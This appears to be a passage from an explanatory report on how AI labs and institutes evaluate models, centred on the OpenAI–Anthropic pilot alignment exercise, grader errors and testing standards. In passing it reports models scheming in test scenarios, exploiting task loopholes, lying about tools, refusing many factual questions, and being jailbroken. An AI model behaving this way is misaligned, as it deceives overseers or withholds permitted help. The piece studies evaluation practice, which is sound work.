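Anthropic's tests had the opposite problem. According to an outside summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, most of them gave models tools through plain text, which isn't how OpenAI recommends using its models and may have disadvantaged its reasoning models. Some tests relied on writing the start of the model's reply, which outsiders can't do with OpenAI's models. Anthropic also used Claude to summarise and score much of the output.

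How the prompts were found also mattered. In a test of conflicts between the system prompt and the user, people at OpenAI had found the user's messages by attacking particular OpenAI models. When the company replayed those messages to Claude, it did slightly better than o3, which OpenAI says was to be expected. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of a large pool of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the prompts on which model A failed, A's failure rate on that set is 100% and B's is 10%, although the two models are equally weak.

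OpenAI's scheming tests raise the same difficulty. Its researchers developed nearly all 13 scenarios against the company's smaller reasoning models, then ran each scenario 100 times per model. They found almost no difference in scheming rates between OpenAI's models and Claude. If the scenarios put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, Claude could have a stronger tendency to scheme despite the similar rates. Because a few scenarios could dominate the average, OpenAI also reported how many scenarios had rates of exactly zero, below 5% and below 50%.

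### What reading the replies resolved

OpenAI tested its own models and Anthropic's on 60 forbidden questions, each in roughly 20 variations. An automated grader scored Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After people reviewed a large selection of the errors, OpenAI concluded that the grader's mistakes explained most of the gap.

In one case, a prompt asked how a landlord could hide discrimination against families, old people and people with disabilities. Opus 4 replied with lawful criteria for choosing tenants and advice to apply them equally. The grader counted this as a failure, apparently because Opus hadn't refused outright. The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with the two Claude models.

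Other disagreements remained after everyone could see the replies. OpenAI counted it as a failure when Claude answered a question about how people had promoted racism in the past. Claude's answer included segregation laws and propaganda, and added that understanding this history helps to counter racism. OpenAI treats the past tense as a disguise for a harmful request, but a history student might ask the same question. Whether Claude failed depends on whose policy is used to judge the answer, and OpenAI had chosen the questions to cover what its own policies prohibit.

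In the factual tests, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions when they had no web access. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also invented facts more often. Here too, both companies could accept the counts and still disagree about which model did better. Someone writing an obituary might prefer the refusals, while o3 might be more useful to a person who checks every answer anyway.

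In another test, the system prompt told the models to speak only in poems, and a user then described a friend's severe allergic reaction. All the models dropped the poetry and gave direct advice. This was a failure under the test's rule, but OpenAI called it a success for alignment.

The companies had no shared protocol to remove their differences, so they disclosed most of them. OpenAI warned readers against sweeping conclusions and said that standardised testing software would make future exchanges easier. It also saw a particular role for independent evaluators, such as the British and American government institutes.

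### Common rules for national institutes

Those institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which also includes Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. Its members have tested some models jointly, and in July 2026 the network published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance that draws on their work. The guidance doesn't report what the joint tests found, but it contains rules for some of the problems that OpenAI and Anthropic met.

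Testers should always score every model in the same way. They should also use the same prompts if they want to know how well a given prompt works on different models, but they may need to tailor the prompt to each model if they want to know what each one can do. By this rule, OpenAI was right to leave out the developer message when comparing responses to the same prompt, but it should have included the message when making a claim about how well GPT-4.1 can resist pressure. The network has in effect adopted the view that the claim being made determines whether prompts may differ between models.

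Another rule limits how far testers can adjust the wording to get a result. They should use a few questions to explore, most of the rest to tune the prompts, and 20–30% only for the final test. With 200 questions, a team might explore with four, tune on 146 and report results on the remaining 50. If a wording works only because it suits the tuning questions, it should do worse on the final 50. The split doesn't show whether the team should have tried personas as well as paraphrases.

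The guidance also recommends using averages to describe typical performance and worst-case figures to assess risk. It advises testers to keep complete records of prompts, replies, judges' verdicts and settings so that others can reproduce and check the results.

However, it applies mainly to tests of ability. It excludes hostile testing, agents, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, though the network says it may cover these in future. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also does not settle how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour. Neither the network nor the playbook therefore offers agreed rules for experiments like the shutdown and blackmail ones.

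### What published evidence can settle

If a laboratory publishes its prompts and logs, other people can check whether the test matches the claim and whether the judge made mistakes. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist read the prompts in an earlier Anthropic paper on sabotage and found that the prompts for one test more or less told the model it was being evaluated (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*). Anthropic's newer tests build on that paper, but nostalgebraist couldn't tell whether their prompts had the same flaw because they aren't public.

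Access to full records can change a headline figure. When the evaluation group METR tested GPT-5.4, it first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting loopholes, and removing these lowered the estimate to about six hours. People could see from the records what the model did, but they still had to decide which shortcuts counted as cheating.

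Once prompts are published, developers can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. NIST has therefore started a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, initially for models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Keeping prompts secret makes a high score harder to fake, but it also prevents critics from arguing about whether the prompts were fair. A tester could reduce this conflict by releasing old prompts after replacing them.

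Critics can replicate a study to check whether its result holds when a different team makes the choices. In the shutdown dispute, they confirmed that clearer instructions had an effect but couldn't establish whether the original instruction was clear enough. Replication works best when critics can run the same model, which becomes impossible once a company withdraws it.

Preregistration deals with choices that people make after seeing the results. The network's guidance describes a strict version, in which testers approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they start testing the model. A preregistered forecast, such as OpenAI's predictions for GPT-5.4, can also turn out to be wrong when compared with real data. That comparison can show that lying about tools became three times as common, but not whether this matters more than a small rise in help with violence.

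Peer review can catch a missing control or an exaggerated conclusion, but reviewers don't normally rerun the experiments. Peer review also doesn't guarantee good measurement, since the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues criticised had appeared at leading conferences.

All these procedures are better at settling how often a model fails than which failures matter. A developer's published rules for its models can't always settle the second question, because the right response under them is sometimes unclear. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a trade-off between the values in such rules. They found thousands of cases in which the rules contradicted each other or allowed more than one interpretation.

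Someone with authority can end a disagreement without settling the underlying question. The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 before there was agreement on how serious its jailbreak was. A buyer has less power, but it can specify the prompts it cares about and refuse a product that fails on them. NIST reports that its AI centre will support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI through the General Services Administration. That could make voluntary tests commercially important, at least to companies that want government contracts.

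### Should developers choose?

Developers have a good claim to choose which prompt changes count because they can see which prompts users send, which tools the model has and which changes are coming. An outsider with a poor setup can badly underestimate a model. In its playbook, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the software around it preserved relevant information as the session grew. Testing without this feature would have made the model seem weaker and safer than it was. OpenAI therefore asks outsiders who measure its models' abilities to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own coding agent.

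Developers can also update their tests faster than a legislature can amend a law. If the AI Act had listed the common jailbreaks of 2024, companies might now be defending against those and neglecting newer ones.

The objection is that developers gain from a narrow set of prompts. OpenAI's playbook recommends that safeguard tests match the attacker in the claim, and warns that too large a budget could exaggerate the danger. Both points are reasonable, but a developer benefits whenever testers assume a poorer or less skilled attacker. The playbook is also meant to inform national and international standards, so OpenAI is helping to write rules that others may later use to judge its models. This doesn't show that the company has chosen unfairly, and in the 2025 exercise it published results in which Claude did better than its own models.

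Outside testers can take over some of the choices in a robustness test. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI supplied the harmful requests, and so decided what counted as harmful, but the institute devised the attack and decided how hard to try. It found a universal jailbreak that worked on all of the requests. It is probably more important for an outside tester to control the effort put into the attack than the list of harmful requests.

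The institute has also shown that outsiders can build realistic tests if a company cooperates. UK AISI tested three Anthropic models for sabotage of research and found none. One was a preview of Opus 4.5, which the institute could include only because it had early access. When the institute ran real tasks through its testing software, the models couldn't reliably tell those runs from the original records of use, though they could sometimes recognise the scenarios written to test safety.

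A developer could also keep control of its tests but give up some control over how it summarises the results. Cisco wants developers to publish attack success rates for each family of strategies with every model release. A company that did this couldn't hide a weakness to one family in an average over many, and critics could more easily spot a missing family.
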